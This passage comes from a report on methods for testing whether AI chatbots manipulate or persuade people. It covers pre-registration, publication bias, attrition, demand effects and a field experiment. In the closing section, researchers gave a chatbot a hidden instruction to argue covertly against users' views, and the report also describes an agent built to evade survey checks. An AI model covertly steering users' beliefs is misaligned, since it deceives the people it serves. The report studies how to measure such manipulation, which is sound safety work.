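Dezfouli and colleagues compared this with 50%, the share they would expect if equal rewards made people indifferent. That baseline is an assumption, since the experiment had no control group that played with randomly timed rewards. A habit of favouring one side of the screen could explain part of the difference, though probably not all 20 points.

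Evidence that the adversary steered people also doesn't show that accurate prediction helped it do so. A better test is to give the adversary a worse model of its opponent. Dezfouli and colleagues did this by training another adversary against Q-learning, a standard formula for learning from rewards. Against the simulated human player, this adversary achieved 58%, compared with 76% for the one trained on human choices. The better model of human choice therefore added about 18 percentage points, but this comparison used only simulated people.

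In another game, players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The adversary changed only the order of the shapes and knew nothing about the individual player. People made 11.7 errors on average in 350 rounds, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The researchers recruited the two groups separately instead of randomly assigning people to them, and excluded anyone with 32 or more errors, so part of the difference could come from who was in each group.

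The last game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a person could invest up to 20 units. The investment tripled in value, and the adversary chose how much to repay. When trained to maximise its own earnings, the adversary repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the final round. It earned more than a program that repaid at random, but random repayment is easy to beat, and a simple rule of building trust and then cheating might have done as well. When trained to equalise earnings, the adversary narrowed the gap between the two players, so the same method can also make outcomes fairer.

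### How much does prediction skill add?

The closest test in conversation comes from another part of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to forecast how far a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one forecast to be most persuasive. These forecasts include noise and drift, like those in the previous section, but that matters less when choosing between replies to the same person, because much of both would be the same whichever reply they got.

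The study randomized whether a chatbot used these forecasts, so the comparison isolates their effect. They increased influence by 2.32 points for two open-source Llama models and by an average of 0.63 points for more advanced commercial models, perhaps because the commercial models' candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. But the forecaster may have partly learned what persuades people in general. With its help, the Llama models made more factual claims, which tended to persuade people regardless of who they were, and a slightly smaller share of the claims was accurate. Giving the forecaster personal data added less than a point.

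No known experiment has shown that a chatbot is more influential if it is good at predicting the opinions people would hold without its influence, which is the skill that helped Model A. Knowing people's starting opinions and backgrounds added about half a point to chatbots' effect in the largest political trial, and forecasting people's responses has added between about half a point and two points. The chatbots in that trial date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make better use of what they know. None of them chose whom to talk to, and that choice could matter more than the wording if some people are much easier to persuade than others.

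An evaluator could test this by randomly splitting people into two groups and giving the same chatbot accurate forecasts for one group and shuffled forecasts for the other. If the chatbot used the forecasts only to choose its words, the difference in belief between the groups afterwards would be the influence that accurate prediction added. If it also used them to choose whom to talk to, each group would need its own placebo conversations.

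## What should be fixed before the data come in?

Random assignment does not stop researchers from running several trials, or measuring several outcomes, and reporting only those that worked. Research on nudges shows how much this can distort a field. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, a meta-analysis, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) pooled the results of more than 200 studies and found that nudges changed behaviour by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. They later corrected this to 0.43, which is more than five times the effect of Model A's chats.

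Mertens and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish positive, statistically significant results more often than others. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones. A small study can reach significance only by finding a large effect, so this pattern appears when small studies with weak results go unpublished. They calculated that the average effect would fall to 0.31 if the bias were moderate and, in the corrected data, to 0.08 if it were severe. They thought the evidence only partly supported the severe case, and kept the unadjusted average as their main result.

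### One dataset, several averages

Critics published three replies in July 2022, all based on the same data. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) combined several statistical models of publication bias, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) tried three other corrections for publication bias.

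| Analysis | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, unadjusted | 0.43 |
| Mertens and colleagues, assuming moderate bias | 0.31 |
| Mertens and colleagues, assuming severe bias | 0.08 |
| Maier and colleagues, all results | 0.04 |
| Maier and colleagues, only the most precise result from each study | 0.11 |
| Szaszi and colleagues, three methods | −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08 |

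The third reply, *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2022), found that in four of the six areas of behaviour, the reported effects stopped abruptly at or just below zero, as they would if researchers had suppressed unfavourable results. A few very large effects also pulled up the average, so nearly two-thirds of the effects were below it.

The title of Maier's paper is easy to misread. The data were about equally likely whether or not nudges have an average effect, so they gave no evidence either way. When only the most precise results were included, the data were about three times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none. In a *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, the team wrote that they would now title the paper "No Overall Evidence", because some nudges may well work. They estimated that 21.5% of the effects exceed 0.3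 standard deviations after correction.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) makes a more basic objection to the models behind the near-zero averages, which assume that the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If the curve is centred near zero, about half of all nudges should backfire, yet 91% of the reported effects are positive, so the models treat many negative results as missing. But the same pattern would appear if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Using a method that doesn't assume a bell curve, the critique estimates the average effect behind the positive results at 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.60).

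The objection to the bell curve is a good one, but 0.37 leaves out the nudges that came out negative, so it doesn't describe nudges as a whole. Even if true effects followed a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the positive ones would average 0.24. Someone about to try a new nudge doesn't know whether its effect will be positive. According to *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025), researchers can't yet reliably predict whether a nudge will work, do nothing or backfire.

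Researchers can also select results within a paper by reporting only one of several outcomes or subgroups. *The real problem of that nudge meta-analysis*, a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, argues that this matters more than the dataset's best-known flaw, which is that it includes papers by researchers whose work the blog doesn't trust. Statistical corrections can't fully reconstruct unreported results.

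### The full record of two nudge units

Two of the largest American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies, gave DellaVigna and Linos (2022) the results of every trial the units had run, including unreported ones. *RCTs to Scale* compares 126 of these trials, covering 23 million people, with 26 trials from academic journals. The 2020 working-paper version also reports how large the trials were.

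| | Academic trials | Nudge-unit trials |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in people taking the desired action | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Increase relative to the control group | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Median number of people per treatment group | 484 | 10,006 |
| Effect a typical trial had an 80% chance of detecting | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |

Small trials and selective publication can together inflate published effects. Suppose every nudge has a true effect of 1.4 points, and journals publish only significant increases. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 6.3 points has a standard error of about 2.25 points, so its estimate must exceed 4.4 points to be significant. About 9% of such trials would be published, and their estimates would average 5.5 points, almost four times the true effect. Nearly all trials as large as the nudge units' would be published, so their average would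 stay at 1.4 points.

The academic papers fit this explanation. DellaVigna and Linos took the most significant result in each paper and found more than four times as many just above the usual threshold for significance as just below it. The nudge units' trials showed no such jump. The researchers estimated that an academic trial with no significant result had only about a 10% chance of being written up and published.

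In the final version of the paper, selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the gap between 8.7 and 1.4 points. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. Academics more often approached people in person or redesigned the choice itself, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails. The units also followed outcomes for longer, and reported that institutional constraints kept them further from their preferred designs.

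These explanations are hard to separate. A nudge delivered in person may work better than a letter, but it also costs more per person, so researchers test it on fewer people. A correction that attributes every large effect in a small study to publication bias will also remove some real influence. The working paper had found that bias could account for the whole gap, so the share of the gap attributed to bias depends on the statistical model.

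The nudge-unit average also doesn't directly refute the figure of 0.43. Mertens and colleagues included defaults, which take effect if a person does nothing and had an average effect of 0.62 in the first version of their meta-analysis. DellaVigna and Linos left defaults out of their main analysis. Only 7% of their studies met the inclusion criteria of Mertens and colleagues, who excluded trials that combined several techniques.

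Wider reviews have found a similar drop. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined 269 meta-analyses of nudges, incentives and other measures. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after they adjusted for publication bias.

### What to register and why

DellaVigna and Linos found no evidence that any of the academic nudge trials in their sample had been pre-registered. Researchers pre-register a trial by publishing a dated record of their hypotheses, measures, exclusions and analysis before they see the data. Readers can then distinguish a planned result from one that the researchers picked out afterwards.

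Evaluations of AI manipulation need protection against bias in both directions. An academic usually benefits from finding a large effect, but a developer testing its own model may prefer to find none. Each item in this table removes a choice that either could otherwise make after seeing the results.

| Item to register | Loophole it closes |
|---|---|
| Quantity estimated | Reporting whichever measure looks most alarming or most reassuring |
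| Baseline | Switching to a control group that makes the effect larger or smaller |
| Topics, and who chose them | Dropping inconvenient topics, or crediting the model with existing disagreement |
| Exclusions | Removing people whose answers spoil the result |
| Direction of the test | Choosing a more lenient test once the direction of the effect is known |
| Stopping rule | Recruiting people until the result is significant |
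| Model version and prompts | Testing many combinations and reporting one |
| Treatment of refusals | Dropping conversations in which the model declined to persuade |
| Smallest effect that would matter | Calling a trivial effect dangerous, or a small trial's null result reassuring |

The plan should name one measure of the effect as the main result and give its formula, because the same data can produce very different figures. Model A raised rejection of its statements from 60% to 64%. An evaluator could truthfully report this as an effect of 4 percentage points, a 7% relative increase, odds 19% higher, or a persuasion rate of 10% if nobody moved the other way. The plan should also say when people will answer, since an effect measured straight after a chat may be much larger than one measured a month later.

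Exclusions are safest if they depend only on what was known before people were randomly assigned to groups. An evaluator can exclude people who failed an attention check before assignment, because this treats both groups alike. Excluding people who seemed bored by the chat is riskier, because the chat may have caused the boredom. The treated group would then lose its least receptive members, while the control group would keep similar people. The plan should also name any subgroups the evaluator intends to analyse, such as older people or strong partisans.

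Evaluators usually choose a two-sided test, which can detect an effect in either direction. A one-sided test at the same 5% significance level requires less evidence for an effect in the chosen direction, because it ignores effects in the other. An evaluator who picks the direction after seeing the result will raise a false alarm 10% of the time when the model has no influence.

Checking the results repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an evaluator tests at the 5% level after each fifth of the participants and stops at the first significant result, that chance rises to about 14%. The evaluator can still plan to look early if the plan sets a stricter threshold for each look.

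The plan should give the exact model version, because developers sometimes update a model without renaming it. It should also include the full instructions, the settings that control randomness and the dates of the trial, and set out how to handle conversations in which the model refuses, as GPT-5.2 usually did when told to promote a conspiracy theory. Keeping those conversations, dropping them or excluding the model could each lead to a different conclusion. A sensible plan is to keep all participants in their assigned groups for the main result and report the refusal rate beside it.

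The smallest effect that would matter determines how many people the trial needs. Past publications are a poor guide to what effect size to plan for. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to forecast the nudge units' average effect, the median forecast was 4 percentage points, but the actual effect was 1.4. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a trial planned around 4 points would have about an eighth of the people it needed to detect an effect of 1.4.

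This figure also determines which results would be reassuring. Suppose an evaluator decides that moving 2 people in 100 would matter. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the effect is smaller than that, so the evaluator should require the whole confidence interval to lie below 2 percentage points. If about 60% of people reject the statement anyway and the model has no influence, a trial that doesn't adjust for first answers needs about 9,400 people per group for an 80% chance of meeting that standard.

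Plans sometimes have to change, for example when a developer withdraws a model halfway through a trial. The evaluator should then report as much of the planned analysis as possible and label any other analyses as unplanned, as Velez and colleagues did with the post hoc analyses of their eight-week experiment.

### Choosing the best prompt

Evaluators often try many prompts to find out how persuasive a model can be. This is reasonable, since an attacker may use the most effective prompt. But it is a mistake to report that prompt's score from the same data used to select it.

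Suppose an evaluator tests several prompts that have no influence. Each prompt has a treatment group of 250 people and its own control group of 250, and 60% of participants reject the statement. Each estimated effect then has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points. The second column shows the expected value of the largest estimated effect, assuming the errors are independent and normally distributed.

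| Prompts tried | Average apparent effect of the best one | Chance that at least one seems significantly persuasive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 2.5% |
| 5 | 5 points | 12% |
| 20 | 8 points | 40% |
| 100 | 11 points | 92% |

When 20 prompts have no effect, the best one still appears, on average, to move 8 people in 100. The academic nudge papers had the same problem, because whether a paper was published seemed to depend on the most significant of the nudges it tested.

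Real prompts differ in their effects, so the best performer will usually be better than average, but by less than it seems. Suppose the true effects of 20 prompts average 4 points, with a standard deviation of 2. In a trial of this size, the best performer will show an effect of about 13 points, but its true effect will average only 5.6. The difference is due to luck and won't carry over to new people.

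The evaluator can solve the problem with a fresh sample by registering the winner, recruiting people who took no part in the first round, and reporting only their results. But the second trial has to be large enough to detect the true effect. If the evaluator plans for an effect of 13 points, the trial will have about 200 people per group and only about a one in five chance of detecting an effect of 5.6 points. For an effect of that size, it needs about 1,200 people per group.

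If a second trial is impossible, the evaluator can shrink the winner's estimate towards the average for all the prompts, and should shrink it more when the estimates are noisy. Maier and colleagues did this with the largest reminder effect in the nudge dataset, which came from a subgroup of 20 people who received sleep reminders. The adjustment reduced the estimate from 1.18 standard deviations to 0.07. Shrinkage is less reliable than new data because it requires assumptions about how much the true effects vary.

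The evaluator should also state in the plan how many prompts they tried and how they chose between them. Otherwise a developer could privately test 20 prompts, register the least persuasive and run a flawless trial of it.

### The 2024 conspiracy study

Problems later emerged with the exclusions and data files of one of the best-known AI persuasion experiments. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. The conversations reduced belief by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later.

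In June 2026 the journal *Science* published an editorial expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about a paper while the journal looks into it. Meagan Phelan's summary, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, describes two problems. The published analysis code did not apply the participant screening criteria as the article described. An error in the code for merging files also added extra "spliced" rows to the public dataset. These problems made it hard to reproduce some of the exact figures in the paper.

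The researchers reported the problems to *Science* themselves and supplied a corrected analysis that starts from the raw data. They say the new results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. *Science* was still evaluating the corrections when the notice appeared, and no later decision is known as of early December 2026.

The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The notice is therefore a reason to wait before quoting the paper's exact figures, but not a reason to conclude that the chatbot had no effect.

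Screening rules can matter a great deal in this kind of study. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined data from a public website where visitors could try the chatbot. Among people who wrote at least a short description, an AI screener classified 44% as not having described a conspiracy theory. Two-thirds of these people went on to discuss their descriptions with the chatbot anyway. If everyone who passed the screening also continued, about a third of the conversations were with people the screener had rejected. The website's visitors were not the experiment's participants, and there was no control group, but an evaluator with similar data would have to decide whether to include people who failed the screening.

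In the website data, 6% of people rated their confidence in the theory at 0 both before and after the chat. Dollman suggests excluding them, since they never believed it. But that rule depends on their second answer, which the chat might have changed. In a randomised trial, it is safer to exclude everyone who starts at 0, whatever they answer later. Dollman also argues for keeping people who start below 50, because a fall from 40 to 20 halves their belief just as a fall from 80 to 40 does. Keeping or excluding them is defensible if the evaluator decides in advance.

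A written plan might not prevent a mismatch between an article and its code, so evaluators should register the code as well. They can first test it on invented data with a known effect. If 1,000 invented participants go in, 1,000 rows should come out, and the estimate should be close to the known effect. This would catch many merging errors. As a further check, Nyhan recommends that journals rerun the analysis from the researchers' data and code before accepting a paper. Data-handling mistakes are not unique to this study, and Google DeepMind's team also corrected a filtering error in its manipulation research.

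### What registration can't repair

A registered trial can still have a bad baseline. The three largest effects in DellaVigna and Linos's academic sample came from a Swedish supermarket, where someone dressed as an employee spoke to shoppers about organic bananas. After some of the messages, the organic share of banana sales was 76%, compared with 25% in the control condition. But Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson point out in *Meaningless Means #2* (2022) that the control figure came from the previous week's sales. Prices, the condition of the fruit or the mix of shoppers could have changed between the two weeks, and pre-registering the comparison would not have fixed that. Removing this one paper lowers the academic average from 8.7 points to 6.4, which is still far above the nudge units' 1.4.

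Registering a biased measure in advance does not remove its bias. If an evaluator registers a plan to count midpoint crossings with no control group, noisy answers will still produce false flips. Recruiting more people would make the estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

Registering a trial also doesn't ensure that anyone sees the result. The two nudge units had published only 16 of their 126 trials as academic papers, and significant results were overrepresented among those 16. DellaVigna and Linos could calculate an unbiased average only because both units had kept a report on every trial. A developer that registers its manipulation tests should therefore also commit to publishing all the results by a set date, so that outsiders can notice if one is missing.

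## What can still go wrong in a randomised persuasion trial?

Random assignment makes two groups alike, on average, at the start of a trial. They can become different later if people leave or researchers drop some of them from the analysis. Even if everyone stays, their answers can be misleading, for example if one group feels more pressure than the other to say what the researcher wants to hear.

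### When stubborn people leave

Suppose a chatbot tries to get people to reject a statement but changes nobody's mind. In each group of 1,000 people, 600 already reject it. In the persuasion group, 100 of the 400 who accept it get tired of arguing and close the chat.

| | Persuasion group | Placebo group |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reject the statement | 600 | 600 |
| Quit before the final question | 100, all of whom accept it | 0 |
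| Rejection among those who finish | 600 of 900 (67%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) |

An evaluator who compares only the people who finished will report a statistically significant effect of almost 7 points, even though the true effect is zero. The bias can also make the chatbot look less persuasive than it is, if the people it quickly convinces see no reason to continue.

Equal dropout rates don't rule out this bias. Suppose 100 people in the placebo group also quit, out of boredom and regardless of their opinions. Of the 900 who remain, 540 reject the statement, which is still 60%. Both groups have now lost a tenth of their members, and the false effect is as large as before.

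The best remedy is to put the final question to everyone assigned, including people who abandon the chat. If some answers are still missing, the evaluator can calculate the effect twice, filling the gaps first with the most favourable answers possible and then with the least favourable. In the table's example, this gives a range from 0 to 10 points. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) also recommends double sampling, an extra effort to reach some of the people who left. If the evaluator paid a random 50 of the 100 quitters to answer, and all 50 did, their answers would show that the quitters accept the statement.

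These ranges quickly become too wide to be useful. In the American election experiment, 16% of participants did not answer the follow-up survey. If each group lost that share, the missing answers could shift the result by up to 16 points in either direction on a 100-point scale. The estimated lasting effect was less than one point.

### Choosing whom to analyse afterwards

Researchers can create the same bias themselves by analysing only people who finished, engaged with the chat or passed a later check. Montgomery and colleagues reviewed 75 experiments published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014. In 35 of them, the researchers selected participants by, or adjusted for, something the treatment could have changed.

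One experiment shows how much results can be distorted by splitting people according to an answer they gave after the treatment. About 1,200 people read a short biography of Allison Eid, a judge in Colorado, and said how likely they would be to vote to keep her in office. For a random half, the biography added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee, which lowered support by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. The researchers then split people by how close they felt to Eid politically, based on a question about her views asked after the biography. Trump's endorsement now seemed to raise support by 0.26 points among people who felt close to her and to lower it by 0.46 among the rest.

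Both figures are misleading because the endorsement had made Eid seem more conservative. As a result, the people who felt close to her were mostly centrists in the control group and more conservative in the treated group. Comparing these two sets of people mixes the effect of the endorsement with the difference between centrists and conservatives.

A chatbot evaluator would make this mistake by analysing only people who rated the chatbot as trustworthy. People who have just changed their minds may trust it more, so the effect would probably look too large. Montgomery and colleagues advise measuring attention and other traits before random assignment. But Blackwell and colleagues point out that such questions can prime people, for example by making them see what follows in a more partisan light. Asking the questions in a separate, earlier survey reduces this risk, although some studies have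 found priming that lasted for weeks.

### Guessing what the researcher wants

Participants who spend ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for a fuel tax, and are then asked about fuel tax, can easily guess what the researcher hopes to find. They may give that answer to be helpful, which psychologists call a demand effect. This usually inflates the result, though some participants may do the opposite of what they think the researcher wants.

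A placebo conversation about travel doesn't stop participants from giving the answer they think the researchers want, because it gives only the placebo group no hint of what that answer is. Randomly assigning the chatbot to argue for or against the tax can make the problem worse. Participants trying to help would shift their answers in opposite directions in the two groups, and the measured difference would include both shifts.

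Experiments suggest that demand effects are often small. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known studies with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected. Telling them did not change the results. In a further test, they offered people 25 cents to give answers that supported the hypothesis. The bonus raised one effect by 14 points among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, but made no clear difference in samples from another supplier.

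Mummolo and Peterson calculated that, in the worst case, people who guess the hypothesis without being told it might inflate an average effect from about 18 points to 21. An extra 3 points would hardly matter for a large effect, but it would be most of Model A's 4-point effect.

The null results may also reflect inattention. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, relays this objection from the researcher Gaurav Sood. Mummolo and Peterson's data partly support it, since many participants could not identify the hypothesis minutes after reading it. A long chat holds people's attention better than a paragraph in a survey, so demand effects may be more likely in a chat.

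An evaluator can measure how much experimenter demand could matter by deliberately creating some, as *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) proposes. Suppose researchers tell half of each group that they expect high support for the tax and the other half that they expect low support. After the persuasive chat, support averages 52 with the high hint and 48 with the low hint. After the placebo chat, it averages 41 with the high hint and 39 with the low hint. The effect without demand is then between 7 points (48 − 41) and 13 points (52 − 39), provided that the hints are at least as strong as any pressure people already felt.

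Across 11 standard tasks, de Quidt and colleagues obtained bounds averaging 0.13 standard deviations. They consider this modest, but Model A's effect is smaller still, at about 0.08. In their 2017 working paper, they also report that asking people to change their behaviour as a favour had much larger effects than stating an expectation, and that attentive participants seemed to respond more.

*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a recent review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that demand effects are likely to have a limited impact and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* describes a harsher test, in which researchers tried to distort results by putting strong, opposite demands on the two groups. The researchers could not hide or reverse a real effect, but in larger online samples they could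 create an apparent effect where none existed. Demand effects therefore threaten a claim that a chatbot has a small influence more than a claim that it has a large one.

### Asking the same question twice

Asking for people's opinions before the chat as well as after it makes a trial more precise, but people may then stick to their first answer. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) found no sign of this in six experiments and recommended asking twice whenever possible. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) tested it with 13,163 people, randomly varying whether an experiment asked its question once or twice. Asking twice reduced the measured effects by about 20% on average (95% confidence interval 12% to 29%) and roughly halved the standard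 errors.

Asking participants both before and after the persuasion attempt is usually worth the bias it can introduce. If asking beforehand shrinks a 4-point effect by 20%, the bias is 0.8 points. With 2,300 people per group, asking only afterwards gives a standard error of about 1.4 points. Asking twice would halve the standard error, and the typical error would be about 1.1 points with the bias included. With more than about 5,500 people per group, asking only afterwards would be more accurate.

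Asking participants for their views both before and after the persuasion attempt makes the model look less influential, and so safer, than it is. Putting more questions between the two measurements did not reduce this bias in Jordan's experiments. An evaluator can estimate the bias by leaving out the first question for a random subset of participants, which is worth doing when a developer wants to show that its model has little influence.

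A riskier way to save money is to give each person both the persuasive chat and the placebo, in random order. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that the combined estimate equals the true effect only if the average carryover from the first condition to the second is the same in both orders. Suppose the persuasive chat raises support by 10 points, 6 of which remain after the placebo that follows, and the placebo has no lasting effect. People who have the persuasive chat first then show a difference of only 4 points between their two answers, while people who have it second show the full 10. The trial averages these and estimates an effect of 7 points instead of 10.

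The usual statistical test for carryover is weaker than the test for the effect, so passing it is little reassurance. Liu and Zhang still favour crossover designs where researchers have good reason to expect equal carryover. Researchers will rarely have such a reason in a persuasion trial on a single topic, because a persuasive chat is meant to have a lasting effect and a placebo is not. The evaluator can avoid the problem by analysing only each participant's first conversation.

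### Respondents that aren't people

Most of these trials recruit participants online, where some answers may come from software. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that gives coherent survey answers and evades data-quality checks. This proves that such fraud is possible, but not that it is common. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a later study examined about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and found that fewer than 1% contained text probably not written by a human. Among 400 responses from a thirteenth company, about 16% did.

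Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood overstates the threat by treating different risks as the same. Prolific, a company that sells access to survey participants, funded the study of the 13 companies, and one member of Rothschild's team works there. This commercial interest is a reason for caution, but the large gap between the companies suggests that the choice of company matters a great deal.

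Bots can bias the result in either direction. If 16% of participants are bots that ignore the chat, a real effect of 4 points will be measured as about 3.4. But a bot built on a language model may read the chatbot's arguments and agree with them. If the 16% were bots of this kind and the chat moved them by 30 points, the measured effect would be about 8 points. Evaluators should screen for bots before random assignment, for example with a short writing task. Removing participants because their side of the chat looks automated would again select on something the treatment could have affected.

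### A chatbot that refuses or changes

The chatbot can also behave differently than planned. If a model refuses to promote a conspiracy theory to anyone who sounds distressed, excluding the refused conversations from the analysis removes distressed people from only one group. This makes the model look less persuasive than it is if distressed people are the easiest to convince, and more persuasive if they are the hardest.

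A good plan keeps everyone in the analysis, whether or not the model complied, and so measures the effect of the instruction. To learn how persuasive the model is when it complies, an evaluator could have it draft an opening message under both instructions before each person is randomly assigned to one. The drafts would use what that person has written about the theory. Only people for whom the model complies with both instructions would enter the trial. The result would apply only to such people, and the model might still refuse later in the conversation.

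If the developer updates the model halfway through the trial, the comparison remains fair as long as both groups were recruited at the same pace. But if the old version moves people by 2 points and the new one by 10, the measured effect will be about 6, which describes neither version. Filling one group before the other is worse, because the update, or a week's news, would then affect only one of them. Evaluators can use a fixed version where the developer offers one, run the groups side by side and record the version used in every conversation. They can also compare results by week, since the date someone joins is fixed before they are randomly assigned to a group.

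### Immediate answers, lasting beliefs and actions

A trial that avoids these biases can still measure the effect at the wrong time. In the experiments that compared AI with expert debaters, most of the AI's effect had faded by the follow-up survey. The immediate and follow-up measurements both estimate influence, and which one matters depends on the harm. A fraudster needs the victim to believe a story only until the bank transfer goes through, whereas a campaign that talks to voters in September needs the effect to last until the November election.

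Beliefs are also an imperfect guide to actions. In Google DeepMind's policy experiments, Gemini was better than the information cards at changing stated views, but not clearly better at getting people to commit money. An evaluator worried about donations or votes should measure those, or the closest safe equivalent. But real money doesn't automatically remove demand effects. In their 2017 working paper, de Quidt and colleagues found little evidence that people were less sensitive to the researchers' wishes when the stakes were real.

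### Do trials miss how AI persuades?

Wardle, Brown and Scales argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (*Media and Communication*, July 2026) that measuring short-term changes in attitude is not enough to understand how AI persuades. They accept that randomised trials can establish cause and effect, and expect them to remain essential. But a chatbot's replies depend on what each person writes, unlike a leaflet, which is the same for every reader, so in their view the researcher cannot control the intervention itself.

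Wardle and colleagues also argue that persuasion depends on what people think they are talking to. They cite transcripts from the 2024 conspiracy study in which some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive or gullible, and one complained of "talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses". The critics worry that the conversations may have strengthened such participants' beliefs, and that an average would hide this.

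The experimenters' best reply is that a trial doesn't need identical conversations. Psychotherapy sessions differ too, but researchers can still randomly assign people to therapy and measure whether they improve. A chatbot trial measures the effect of being assigned to a particular model with particular instructions, including everything the model goes on to say. Trials can also go beyond short-term attitudes, as the conspiracy study did by following people for two months. Researchers can ask people before the chat whether they trust AI, then compare the effects on those who do and those who don't.

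It also takes a trial to tell whether trying to talk someone out of a belief has strengthened it. If she responds angrily, the transcript shows that she resisted, but not what she would have believed without the chat. Even if she rates her belief as stronger afterwards, the rise could be noise, as it often was in studies of backfire effects.

A randomised trial can give convincing evidence of whether a chatbot changes minds and by how much, but its evidence of why is weaker. In the conspiracy study, the chatbot wrote about 1.4 million words from a single paragraph of instructions. Wardle and colleagues noticed that, without being told to, it often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that relies on open questions and reflective listening. The trial can't show whether those techniques caused the change in belief, or whether another model given the same paragraph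 would have used them. Researchers could test whether the techniques change beliefs by randomly assigning people to chatbots that do or don't use them, but they would first have to read the transcripts to know which techniques to test.

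## Do effects found in assigned conversations appear in ordinary use?

In almost every trial described so far, researchers paid people to have a conversation that was meant to change their minds. In ordinary use, nobody has to have that conversation, so a company that wanted to influence its users through a chatbot would have to wait for them to raise a suitable subject, or have the chatbot raise it and risk annoying them. In their eight-week field experiment of 2026, Velez and colleagues tested how much a chatbot could influence users under these conditions.

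### Eight weeks of covert argument

The researchers built a chatbot service similar to ChatGPT and emailed invitations to about five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. In the first four weeks, they paid the people who enrolled to use it for everyday tasks, such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to it and come to trust it. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

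- **Covert group (1,422 people).** The assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It was to do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject came up naturally.
- **Control group (1,106 people).** The assistant had no such instruction.
- **Overt group (632 people).** The assistant had no such instruction either, but the final survey included one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

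For the next eight weeks, everyone could earn $4 a week by having at least ten conversations on any subject. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to many everyday questions about work and money.

In the final survey, participants answered three questions about basic income, had a short chat, and then answered the questions again. The covert and control groups chatted about autumn. The covert effect comes from the answers before the chat, and the overt effect from the answers after it.

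| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | just below 0 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| People compared | 2,566 | 1,406 |

Velez and colleagues describe the covert effect as statistically significant based on a one-sided test (p = 0.025), which they had registered before collecting any outcomes. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.05, and the confidence interval just includes zero. The covert argument may therefore have had no effect, and even the upper end of the interval is only about a fifth of the overt effect.

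The comparison group for the covert effect combines the control and overt groups, since both had used the same unmodified assistant up to that point. This increases the group from 898 to 1,412 people and makes the estimate more precise. Combining them seems safe, because their answers before the final chat differed by only 0.009 standard deviations, well within what chance would produce. People also dropped out at almost the same rate in all three groups, about 19%.

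### Why the covert effect was so small

Much of the covert group never encountered the argument. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to come across basic income, but after five weeks only a third of the group had. They then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page, in all three groups. By the end, the assistant had mentioned basic income to 60% of the covert group, but in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

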